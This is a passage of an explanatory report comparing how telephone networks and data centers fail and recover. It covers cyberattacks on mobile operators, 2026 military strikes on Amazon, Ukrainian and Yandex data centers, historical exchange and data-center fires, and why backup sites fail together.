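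But Salt Typhoon had already been active for about three years when CISA received the study, and new rules would have taken time to pass and longer to apply. One weakness the study identified was an old system that operators use to exchange call information. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used it to break in, though one said it had helped with early reconnaissance. Standards in 2022 might have shortened the campaign, but they probably could not have prevented all of it.

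### How does a cyberattack compare with a bomb?

The attacks on Kyivstar and Unitel affected far more people than any physical attack on a single exchange, but the operators recovered sooner than Verizon did after September 11. In a recent physical attack, in September 2026, Russian drones damaged several network sites in Kyiv (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*).

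| Attack | Type | Who lost service | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Cyber | About 24 million users | Calls in two days, everything in eight |
| Unitel, 2026 | Cyber | Most of about 21 million customers | Main services in eight days |
| Viasat, 2022 | Cyber | Tens of thousands of customers across Europe | Many had to wait for a new modem |
| West Street, 2001 | Physical | About 34,000 customers | Over 90% of lines in two months |
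| Nashville, 2020 | Physical | Customers in several states | Mobile network in three days |
| Kyiv, 2026 | Physical | About 100,000 households | One provider mostly back in two hours |

Unlike a bomb, which affects people who depend on a particular place, a cyberattack affects people who depend on a particular company's systems, so a different kind of backup helps. Kyivstar's customers could not have regained service by traveling to another city, but a rival company's SIM card might have worked where they were.

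Engineers can get wiped servers running again by reloading their software, whereas Verizon had to splice thousands of crushed wires by hand at West Street. But a cyberattack is no easier to recover from if it ruins equipment in people's homes, as the Viasat attack did, or if the operator can't be sure that the hackers have gone. If recovery includes being sure of that, Salt Typhoon has taken longer to clear up than the damage at West Street.

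Cyberattacks can take months to prepare. The Kyivstar hackers needed at least seven months between breaking in and wiping the servers, and the SBU or the company could have caught them at any point. To repeat the attack, they would have had to find a new way in, probably against a more alert company, whereas an army with enough drones can send more the next night without needing access to the network. Flooding a network with traffic is easier to repeat because it doesn't require a break-in, but it did less damage in St. Petersburg. Some hackers break in well before they plan to do any damage. US officials say the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has broken into critical infrastructure for possible later sabotage.

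It also takes longer to establish who is responsible for a cyberattack. Officials named the Nashville bomber within two days. After the Kyivstar attack, a group called Solntsepek claimed responsibility within days, and about two weeks later Vitiuk blamed Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit linked to the group. US officials took about a month to blame Russia's military for the Viasat attack, and did so anonymously at first. For Salt Typhoon, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners have named three Chinese companies that supply China's security ministry and armed forces, but China still rejects the accusation. A government that wants to retaliate, or to deter the next attack, has to either wait for investigators to identify the attacker or act on a guess.

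### When the AI works but users can't reach it

If hackers shut down a mobile operator, an AI company's data centers would keep running but serve fewer people. Moving the chatbot to another data center would not help, because users would still depend on the operator's broken core network. If Angolan chatbot users were divided among the operators in the same proportions as other mobile customers, about three-quarters of them would have lost mobile access in July 2026. Those with a working fixed line could still have used the chatbot at home.

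The AI company can do little about such an outage except offer a smaller model that runs on the phone. An organization that depends on an AI service, such as a hospital, can pay for a second connection from a company with a separate core, although Africell's experience suggests that the second network may be overloaded during the outage. An attack like the one on SkyNet would be less serious for many users, because typed conversations need very little data and can tolerate delays. Spoken conversations would be disrupted much like phone calls.

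An attack on modems would mainly hurt remote sites, such as a wind farm that sends its readings to an AI model for analysis. Each site might be cut off until a new modem arrived, even if the model was still working. Enercon's turbines kept running because they did not need outside instructions. Machines that depend on a distant AI model for their next action would need a similar fallback, or at least a safe way to stop.

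Espionage in the telephone network would not stop AI chatbots from working. Chatbot apps normally encrypt messages between the phone and the company's servers, so a spy with access to the operator's network could see which service someone used and when, but not what they wrote. Ordinary text messages don't have this protection, so the spy could also read the login codes that some online services still send by text. An AI company can stop sending codes this way without waiting for the operators to remove the spies.

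## What happened when data centers were struck in 2026?

The attacks on Kyivstar and Unitel cut people off from online services that were still running elsewhere. In 2026, armies began attacking the buildings where such services run. Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March, Russia started hitting data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine hit five sites in Russia in October. Most accounts of the damage come from the companies that own the buildings or from governments at war, and both have an interest in how the damage is described.

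### Drones hit Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022. The UAE region has three availability zones, mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. The Stack reported that Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states after US and Israeli strikes killed its leader, Ali Khamenei.

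At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" hit an Amazon data center in mec1-az2 and started a fire, according to an Amazon status update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department shut off the building's power supply and generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn them back on, much as AT&T had to wait for access to its building in Nashville. Snowflake, a US company that runs customers' databases on Amazon's servers, logged the start of its own outage at 4:25 p.m. in *AWS* (2026).

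A second UAE zone, mec1-az3, also failed, and a zone in Bahrain went offline on March 2. Amazon did not mention drones until early on March 3, Gulf time, nearly 36 hours after the fire began. In that update, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, the company said that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon's account is more specific than the news reports that count all three as direct hits, and the company had no obvious reason to play down one strike while admitting the other two.

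Amazon said the strikes damaged the structure of the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that in some cases the water used to put out fires caused further damage (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A server that survived the explosion could therefore still be wet or have no electricity.

The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Amazon at first expected recovery to take "at least a day", because it had to repair the buildings, cooling and power, coordinate with local authorities and make sure that its staff could work safely. By March 3 it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On April 30 it expected recovery to take months.

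### Who lost service in the Gulf?

Bank customers were among the first to notice the disruption. On March 2, people in the UAE could not use phone banking at Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic, or digital banking at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, according to *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (Khan, 2026). Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank described the problems more mildly, as "temporary delays" and "intermittent" disruption respectively, according to *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

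The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay also reported outages, and their users could not complete transactions. Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app used across the Gulf, went down too but recovered much faster than Amazon and was back on Tuesday, March 3. IBTimes UK does not explain how, but Careem may have been able to run the app from another region.

Snowflake's customers in the UAE could not reliably sign in, search their databases or manage their data. On March 2 the company advised customers who already had a replica in another location to switch to it. The others had to wait for Amazon to restore service.

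Some outages that week may have had causes other than Amazon's failures. The Express Tribune noted that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" without naming Amazon. The timing makes a connection likely, especially since about a dozen of Amazon's core cloud services had failed, but a bank's phone lines and apps depend on several suppliers.

Chan reported that the strikes seem to have had limited effects beyond the Gulf, whereas software faults at Amazon have caused outages around the world. People in the UAE, however, lost access to several banks, payment services and a delivery app at once.

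### What reason did Iran give?

Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility to learn what part such centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility for the strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

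The accusation is partly true. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence tasks. But Kahn found no evidence either way on whether the strikes had affected any military computing, and Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim. No public evidence shows that the damaged servers in Bahrain or the UAE were doing military work.

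It is also unclear whether Iran planned the strikes as it later described them. The Guards apparently made a claim about Bahrain on March 4, after Amazon had announced the damage, so they could have called an accidental hit deliberate. The UAE strikes look less like an accident, because drones hit two Amazon facilities directly and two zones went down. Amazon keeps the zones in a region well apart, though within 100 kilometers of each other. If the strikes were deliberate, they were probably the first air strikes aimed at commercial data centers in a war.

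### Iran's later strikes and threats

By the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had announced that they would start targeting technology companies in the region on April 1. They named 18, including the US companies Microsoft, Google and Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*.

They appear to have carried out the threat almost immediately. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Regional news outlets identified the building as one that belonged to the Bahraini telephone company Batelco and also housed Amazon equipment.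 The report of damage to Amazon's operations relies on one anonymous source, but Amazon's Bahrain region did lose a second availability zone in April and went completely offline.

The Guards also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran's Tasnim news agency reported their claim to have "destroyed" Amazon's site in Bahrain. IntelliNews could not verify either claim (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). The UAE denied that Oracle had been attacked (Ground News, *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*). The Guards threatened to punish American companies "much more severely" if attacks on Iran continued.

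On April 30, during a truce, Amazon told customers that its UAE region was "currently unable to reliably support customer applications", although some work still ran normally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026). Amazon urged customers to move everything they could still reach to other regions and to restore the rest from remote backups. It had also stopped billing in the UAE and Bahrain regions while it made repairs, which it expected to take several months, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

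In July the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data center in retaliation for US strikes on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. Amazon did not confirm the attack on its public status page. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not specify what Iran had targeted or damaged, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Guards had already claimed once before to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, so at least one of the two claims was exaggerated.

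Iran reportedly threatened Gulf data centers and cables again in October. Damaging cables could affect far more countries than damaging one data center. Seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Others pass through the Strait of Hormuz. In March, Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik called the closure of both routes at once "a globally disruptive event" and said he did not think it had ever happened.

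### Which data did Amazon lose?

On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon posted an update for each region. News reports summarized the two updates in conflicting ways, so Amazon's own wording is worth reading. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) includes much of it.

In the UAE, Amazon could not restore data and resources "hosted exclusively in mec1-az2", the zone where the fire broke out on March 1. It was still working on the other two zones and on equipment that the whole region shares. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything "hosted exclusively in this Region".

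The loss in Bahrain was therefore broader. Customers in the UAE could still hope to recover their data if they had a usable copy outside mec1-az2, but those in Bahrain could have lost everything even with copies in several availability zones (AZs) there, unless they had another copy outside the country. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

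Some of the coverage blurred this difference:

- Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, quoted the sentence about several zones as if it applied to both countries. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) correctly limits it to Bahrain.
- Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) had the UAE right but reduced a whole region in Bahrain to one facility.
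- The Associated Press wrote in October that Amazon could not restore data at two of the three data centers that Iran had hit. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise counted two facilities. Amazon had named one zone and one region, either of which can contain several data centers.

Amazon did not say how much data it had lost or how many customers the data belonged to. It said that "most" customers had resumed work in other regions, so quite a few may not have.

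Amazon was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised more news in the coming months. It said it would stay in Bahrain for the long term, but its next update there is due in early 2027. By then, the repair that Amazon first thought might take a day will have lasted most of a year. Any new servers will not contain the lost data.

### Kyiv's data centers, September and October

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in earnest in mid-September 2026. The data centers were mostly much smaller than Amazon's and belonged to local internet, hosting and telephone companies. Several were in ordinary office blocks.

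On September 23, an attack damaged data centers in Kyiv that housed equipment for the internet providers UTELS and Pavutyna. About 100,000 households had internet problems, according to Ukraine's digital ministry, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Another provider, Crazy Network, said a strike had damaged a site where networks exchange traffic, disrupting service in Kyiv and parts of central and western Ukraine. These buildings performed some functions of telephone exchanges, so people lost their home connection as well as any websites stored there.

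Strikes on the night of September 23–24 damaged equipment belonging to the hosting company CityHost.UA and destroyed a data center used by another, MiroHost. At least three more internet providers reported disruption.

#### Datagroup and Cosmonova

On September 25, Russia hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data center belonging to Datagroup, a large telecom operator. The strike damaged the data center, but Datagroup said that its services kept running from backup sites and that customers' data was intact.

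A strike on another office building forced Cosmonova's data center to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) dates the strike to September 26, but a New Voice of Ukraine article published that morning dates it to September 25. The earlier date seems more likely, and the shutdown may have followed the next day.

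Cosmonova said that it had preserved its customers' data in backups spread over several locations. Unlike Datagroup, which said it could do so, Cosmonova evidently could not run all of its customers' services from its backup locations straight away. To be on air that evening, a television channel needs working services as well as a safe copy of its files.

Datagroup had to use its backup sites again less than a month later. Overnight into October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment and infrastructure at one of its data centers. The company said the site could not be repaired, but that no staff were hurt and customers still had service, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). If that is accurate, losing an entire data center disrupted service less than the damage at Cosmonova did. However, Datagroup has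 a commercial interest in appearing reliable, and the article includes no outside measurement of its service.

#### Russia's explanation

Russia's defense ministry did not deny targeting data centers, saying on September 26 that they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". The next day it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" with the comment "Mandatory!", which sounds more like a message to civilians than to an army.

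Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said that the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks, though Ukraine would be unlikely to disclose such damage. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, judged that Russia was mainly trying to hurt Ukraine's economy and disrupt daily life because its ground offensives had failed. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, accused Russia of trying to stop people receiving air-raid alerts, a danger that the 2023 attack on Kyivstar had also created.

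The strikes never took the whole country offline. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, and losing one building usually affects only the providers that use it. But the institute expected customers' bills to cover some of the cost of replacing equipment.

By October 19, strikes in Kyiv had also damaged Kyivstar's headquarters, a data center that carried the television service Megogo, and equipment whose loss took the channel Novyny.LIVE off the air. It is less clear how many strikes were meant for data centers. On September 28, for example, a drone hit an office building in Dnipro, but the regional authorities did not say which companies worked there.

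### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, a Russian technology company that runs a search engine, a taxi and delivery service, online payments and a large cloud business. On October 8, a drone strike shut down its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Nobody was reported injured.

Yandex, like Amazon in March, did not mention drones at first. It told cloud customers about a power outage and said that it had moved their work to its other data centers, which were running normally, but warned that customers might not be able to create new resources there. The problem may have been larger than Yandex described. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of its normal level that day.

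It was not clear that day whether Ukraine had meant to hit Yandex. The data center is in a machine-tool plant that Britain had sanctioned for its links to Russia's defense industry, and Ukraine's military had not commented. It became fairly obvious that Yandex was the target after drones hit two more of its data centers, in Kaluga on October 9 and in Vladimir on October 11. Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

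Operations stopped at Sasovo and Vladimir. In Kaluga, the strike "completely knocked out" several modules of the data center, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* called the 63-megawatt Kaluga site the biggest in the country, but 63 megawatts is only about a twentieth of the power drawn by the computing equipment at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

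Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one of its large data centers, but in four days it lost all or part of at least half of them. Sources differ on whether it has five or six.

#### What stopped working?

The outage disrupted Yandex's email, file storage, payment and taxi services, and its voice assistant Alisa failed. Companies that rented Yandex's servers also had problems, including the restaurant chain Vkusno i Tochka, news websites and Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg. Arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases.

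Users of Yandex Pay reported that their funds were frozen, and one said online, "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." Yandex replied that the money was safe but could not say when everything would work again. Potentially the most dangerous failure affected people with diabetes, who reported problems with services that continuously monitor their blood sugar.

The strikes also affected people in countries that were not at war. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex because the service depended on a data center near Moscow. Users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

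Cybersecurity experts also said that traffic from Russian bots had fallen to 49% of its usual level. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said there was less hatred on social media as a result. The timing suggests that many of the bots depended on Yandex's servers or network, but Meduza does not explain how the experts measured the traffic.

#### Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine then turned to other companies. On October 14, drones hit a data center and AI hub in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls this Russia's biggest data center, which contradicts Tom's Hardware unless the two measure size differently. Four days later, a strike hit a data center in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook.

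Neither company revealed much about the damage. People across Russia reported interruptions to banking and other services, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story. Yandex's cloud also failed, so it is difficult to tell which strike caused which outage.

#### How much data did Yandex recover?

By October 23, Yandex's engineers had restored access to 90.47% of the customer data on its cloud, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» почти полностью восстановил доступ к данным клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026). On November 10 the company raised the figure to 97.16%, which means it had recovered about 70% of the data still missing in late October, and said the remaining 2.84% was permanently lost.

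Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimated, from the size of the cloud in 2025, that the loss of under 3% could mean roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files. The percentage doesn't show how many customers lost something important, because a small company could lose its entire customer list without noticeably changing the total.

Yandex said it could not restore 2.84% of customer data in Yandex Cloud because equipment was severely damaged and the affected customers had no backup on its platform. It said everyone who had used its backup tools got all their data back. Before the attacks, customers had to turn on those backups themselves, but Yandex has since switched them on by default for new virtual machines, according to Moskva News Agency's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить 2,84% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026).

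Repairing the data centers will take longer than recovering the files. Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant thought Yandex would need about six months to replace the damaged equipment, and most of those cited by the Associated Press predicted repairs would take months, if not years. Yandex moved its three supercomputers to a new location and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Meduza's November 10 report listed no strikes on Yandex after the third.

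### How do the strikes compare?

The documented losses were overwhelmingly civilian. Iran and Russia both said they were attacking military computing, but neither has produced evidence that its attacks stopped any. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex also affected taxi passengers and courts before they had any visible effect on the front.

The companies recovered at different speeds, but their figures measure different things. Yandex counted the data that customers could reach again. By its own figures, it restored most customers' data within about a month, but it still had to replace much of the equipment. Datagroup counted service from its remaining buildings. Amazon was still repairing a whole region after six months.

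The last column of the table below lists the main source for each entry. Companies and warring governments supplied most of the information, often without outside confirmation.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Outage | Data loss | Recovery | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon, UAE | Two of three zones; banks and apps disrupted | Data held only in mec1-az2 | Region still under repair on September 15 | Company |
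| March and April | Amazon, Bahrain | One zone, then the whole region | Data held only in that region | Next update due in early 2027 | Company |
| April | Oracle, Dubai | None confirmed | None confirmed | Not applicable | Belligerent (Iran); UAE denied the strike |
| July | Amazon, Bahrain | No new outage confirmed | No new loss confirmed | Unknown | Belligerent (Iran) |
| September 23 | UTELS, Pavutyna and others, Kyiv | About 100,000 households | None reported | One provider mostly back in two hours | Belligerent (Ukraine) and companies |
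| September 24 | MiroHost, Kyiv | Hosting equipment destroyed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | News reports |
| September 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Services ran from backup sites | None | No interruption reported | Company |
| September 25 or 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Site shut; television channels interrupted | None | Not disclosed | Company and news reports |
| October 8, 9 and 11 | Yandex, three sites in Russia | Cloud, payments, taxis and other services | 2.84% of customer data | 97.16% accessible by November 10; new equipment may take six months | Company; outside experts for the six months |
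| October 14 | Sberbank, Saratov region | Banking interruptions reported | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | News reports |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Extent not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | News reports |
| October 19 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Services ran from backup sites | Not disclosed | Site beyond repair | Company |

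## Is a data center harder to knock out than a telephone exchange?

When a missile destroyed one of Datagroup's data centers in Kyiv in October 2026, the company said that its customers still had service. When a telephone exchange is destroyed, its customers lose service because their lines physically end in the building. A request to a website or a chatbot can go to any data center that has a copy of the service and enough free machines to run it. That should make an online service much harder to stop than a landline, but only if the copy and the free machines exist, and in the Gulf and in Russia they often didn't.

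Telephone companies can reroute calls too, as long as the calls are only passing through the damaged building. When the exchange in Hinsdale, near Chicago, burned in 1988, it was serving about 38,000 local customers and routing calls for 30 other exchanges. The owner, Illinois Bell, could send the passing calls another way, so the 475,000 customers who depended on Hinsdale only as a gateway kept limited service. The local customers had no service for between six days and two weeks, according to Wiggins (1989), in *Economic Consequences of the Hinsdale, Illinois Bell Fire of May 8, 1988*. Similarly, if a data center is knocked out, users can't get a file stored only there from anywhere else.

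### Five accidents

Investigators have documented accidents much better than wartime strikes, and accidents show how these buildings fail when nobody is trying to destroy them. Big fires are rare in both kinds of building. The Office of the State Fire Marshal and Illinois Commerce Commission's *Hinsdale Central Office Fire Final Report* (1989) found only two major telephone exchange fires before the one at Hinsdale, although the United States alone had more than 11,500 exchanges. The trade site DatacenterDynamics reported that the Uptime Institute, a research and certification company, had details of 25 data center fires, most of which staff or firefighters put out quickly. Neither count is complete, so they don't show which kind burns more often.

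The first of the two earlier exchange fires started shortly after midnight on February 27, 1975, among the cables in the basement of a New York Telephone building on Second Avenue in Manhattan. Some 700 firefighters needed 16 hours to put it out, according to BellTel Retirees, an association of former telephone workers. Investigators decided that the cause was electrical but never identified it exactly. The retirees say that telephone workers from all over the country finished the repair in three weeks, when it would normally have taken up to two years. They aren't neutral judges of their own work, but John Brooks's history *Telephone*, quoted on the network engineers' mailing list NANOG (2001), also describes a huge effort, with a task force of 4,000.

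The Hinsdale fire started on Sunday, May 8, 1988, when a power cable, probably damaged weeks earlier by workers removing old equipment, touched the metal sheath of another cable. The flames covered only 30 by 40 feet, but smoke ruined much of the equipment in the building. Nobody was in the building, and the alarm went to a technician in Springfield, almost 200 miles away, who first took it for a power cut and later called a supervisor instead of the fire department. The supervisor tried to phone the fire department, but the lines were already failing. A second technician drove to the building and saw smoke. Neither the lobby telephone nor his car phone worked, so he asked a passing motorist to report the fire. By then, 38 minutes had passed since the first unmistakable alarm.

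Wiggins estimated that local businesses lost about $300 million, but the real figure could easily be very different. The study used three methods, which gave results between $266 million and $285 million. Their closeness is weak support for the estimate, because all three include the same $30 million for emergency measures, the first extrapolates from a state legislator's estimate, and the third relies on a ratio taken from nine businesses.

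The alarm response was much better than at Hinsdale when a Strasbourg data center run by OVHcloud, a French hosting company, caught fire on March 10, 2021. A guard and two technicians were on duty. The alarm sounded at 12:35 a.m., the guard reached the smoke two minutes later, and firefighters arrived before 1:00, but they couldn't save the building. Fires had started almost simultaneously in a set of batteries and in the power equipment connected to them. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the French government's safety investigation, did not establish why. The building had no automatic extinguishing system, and its designers had let outside air flow through it to cool the servers cheaply. This design also let smoke spread easily, and detectors went off on every floor within 15 minutes.

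In both fires, the backup power made things worse. Batteries and generators kept the electricity on as designed, and at Hinsdale it kept reigniting the cables. That fire went out as soon as someone cut the last of the power, more than two hours after the firefighters arrived. In Strasbourg, firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water until about 2:30 a.m., and by then the whole building was burning.

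Batteries were also involved in the fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025. It broke out while workers were replacing lithium batteries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The same newspaper's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* gives an early count of 96 systems directly damaged out of 647. Officials had shut down the other 551 to protect them. The government later raised the total to 709. Half of those were still down after three weeks, so they must have included many systems that the fire had not damaged.

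The government had two other centers, in Gwangju and Gongju, and had said that the three could take over from one another quickly, but they didn't. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* explains that copying the data to another site was not enough to keep the services running. It also reports that the Daejeon building was a converted telephone exchange, with batteries only 60 centimeters from the servers. *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025) adds that the fire destroyed more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup. Officials announced in December that every system was working again, but that didn't mean every file had been recovered.

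A software fault, rather than a fire, caused Amazon's outage in October 2025. DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on, needs an up-to-date list of its own network addresses. In the Northern Virginia region, three copies of a program, each in a different availability zone, kept this list current. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy fell behind and overwrote the new list with an old one. A second copy, which was deleting outdated lists at the time, then deleted the old list even though it was now in use. The database was still running normally, but other systems could not find its address to connect to it.

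Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. But the system that starts new servers then could not keep up with the backlog, and Amazon did not get everything running normally until the following afternoon. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian among the services affected.

| Accident | Losses | Recovery | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
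| New York, 1975 | Telephone service for more than 170,000 customers | Three weeks | BellTel Retirees |
| Hinsdale, 1988 | 38,000 customers cut off; 475,000 with limited service | Four weeks for full service | Wiggins |
| Strasbourg, 2021 | One building destroyed and another damaged; about 3.6 million websites down | Surviving buildings restarted over the following weeks | BEA-RI (losses) |
| Daejeon, 2025 | 709 government systems down; over 850 terabytes lost | Half in 21 days, all in 95 | The Asia Business Daily, Jennings-Trace |
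| Northern Virginia, 2025 | Many online services interrupted; no damage to buildings | About 15 hours | AWS |

### Which building is tougher?

Data centers aren't always larger than telephone exchanges. According to the Hinsdale inquiry, American exchanges ranged from 400 square feet to more than a million, while the Council on Foreign Relations gives a historical average of about 100,000 square feet for data centers. AI campuses can be much larger. The original plan for Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that Iran has threatened, covered ten square miles. A large site is harder to hide and defend, but also harder to destroy completely. At Yandex's site in Kaluga, drones knocked out several modules rather than the whole data center.

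An exchange needs much less electricity than a data center, so it can run longer without the grid. Hinsdale's batteries could run all of its equipment for at least four hours, and AT&T's in Nashville lasted more than five. At the Strasbourg data center, the electricity company estimated that the batteries would run down in about 20 minutes. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, as much as about 100 American homes, so batteries in an AI data center usually last little longer than it takes generators to start. If the coolant stops flowing, the chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid overheating.

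Large data centers have the advantage of normally being staffed around the clock, whereas by the 1980s telephone companies routinely left exchanges empty at night and on weekends. But this advantage has limits. In the Strasbourg fire, three people raised the alarm quickly and got out safely, but they had no way to stop the fire.

Walls and floors mattered more. Older exchanges had to support heavy electromechanical switches, so many are very solid. The Manhattan exchange had reinforced concrete floors and many internal walls, which the Hinsdale investigators credited with confining the fire. Verizon's building on West Street stayed standing when a 47-story tower collapsed against it. But data centers vary so much that comparing averages may be misleading. In Strasbourg, the building that burned down had treated wooden floors on a steel frame. The concrete building next to it, behind a wall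 designed to resist fire for two hours, was damaged much less, and the damage might have been smaller still if people evacuating hadn't left some fire doors open.

Accidents don't show what a drone or missile would do to a building. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News called data centers "even softer targets" than oil refineries. It didn't compare them with telephone exchanges, and the bombing of Iraq's exchanges in 1991 suggests that thick walls don't help much against an air force.

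The biggest difference is how long it takes to replace the equipment. After the Hinsdale fire, Illinois Bell diverted a new digital switch that was on its way from the factory to another telephone company. Within three weeks of the fire, the switch was carrying half of the local lines. A data center can't usually be refitted with one delivery, and companies buying AI chips in 2026 were already competing for scarce supplies. Yandex has a worse problem, because its three supercomputers use Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily buy, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. But exchanges can also take a long time to repair. After September 11, Verizon needed two months to restore 90% of the lines it had lost around West Street.

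Overall, a telephone exchange is probably the tougher building, and it is usually quicker to replace. This is based on only a handful of cases, and a well-built modern data center might well outlast a neglected exchange. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that data centers are safer because they are newer.

### Why do backup sites fail together?

If a data center isn't tougher than a telephone exchange, its service has to rely on other buildings. Suppose a company has three sites, each with a 1% chance of being down at any given moment, and needs only one to keep the service running. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

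Now suppose that a tenth of each site's failures come from something that disables all three sites at once, such as a shared software fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its probability is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The other nine-tenths are still independent, and the chance that they disable all three sites together is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which is less than one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times higher than the first answer.

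Even with ten sites, the chance of losing all of them would still be about one in a thousand, because the shared fault would disable all ten. The company would do better to find and remove that fault than to add sites. The one-tenth is an assumption, but even if only one failure in a hundred had a common cause, the chance of losing all three sites would still be about 100 times higher than if all failures were independent.

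The address program behind Amazon's October 2025 outage, for example, ran in three zones so that a power cut or fire in one couldn't stop it. But all three copies had the same flaw, and it took two of them working at the same time to trigger it. Some of the trouble also spread to other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers around the world who used a certain kind of login could not run searches in Redshift, an Amazon data analysis service, because Redshift was checking their accounts in Northern Virginia.

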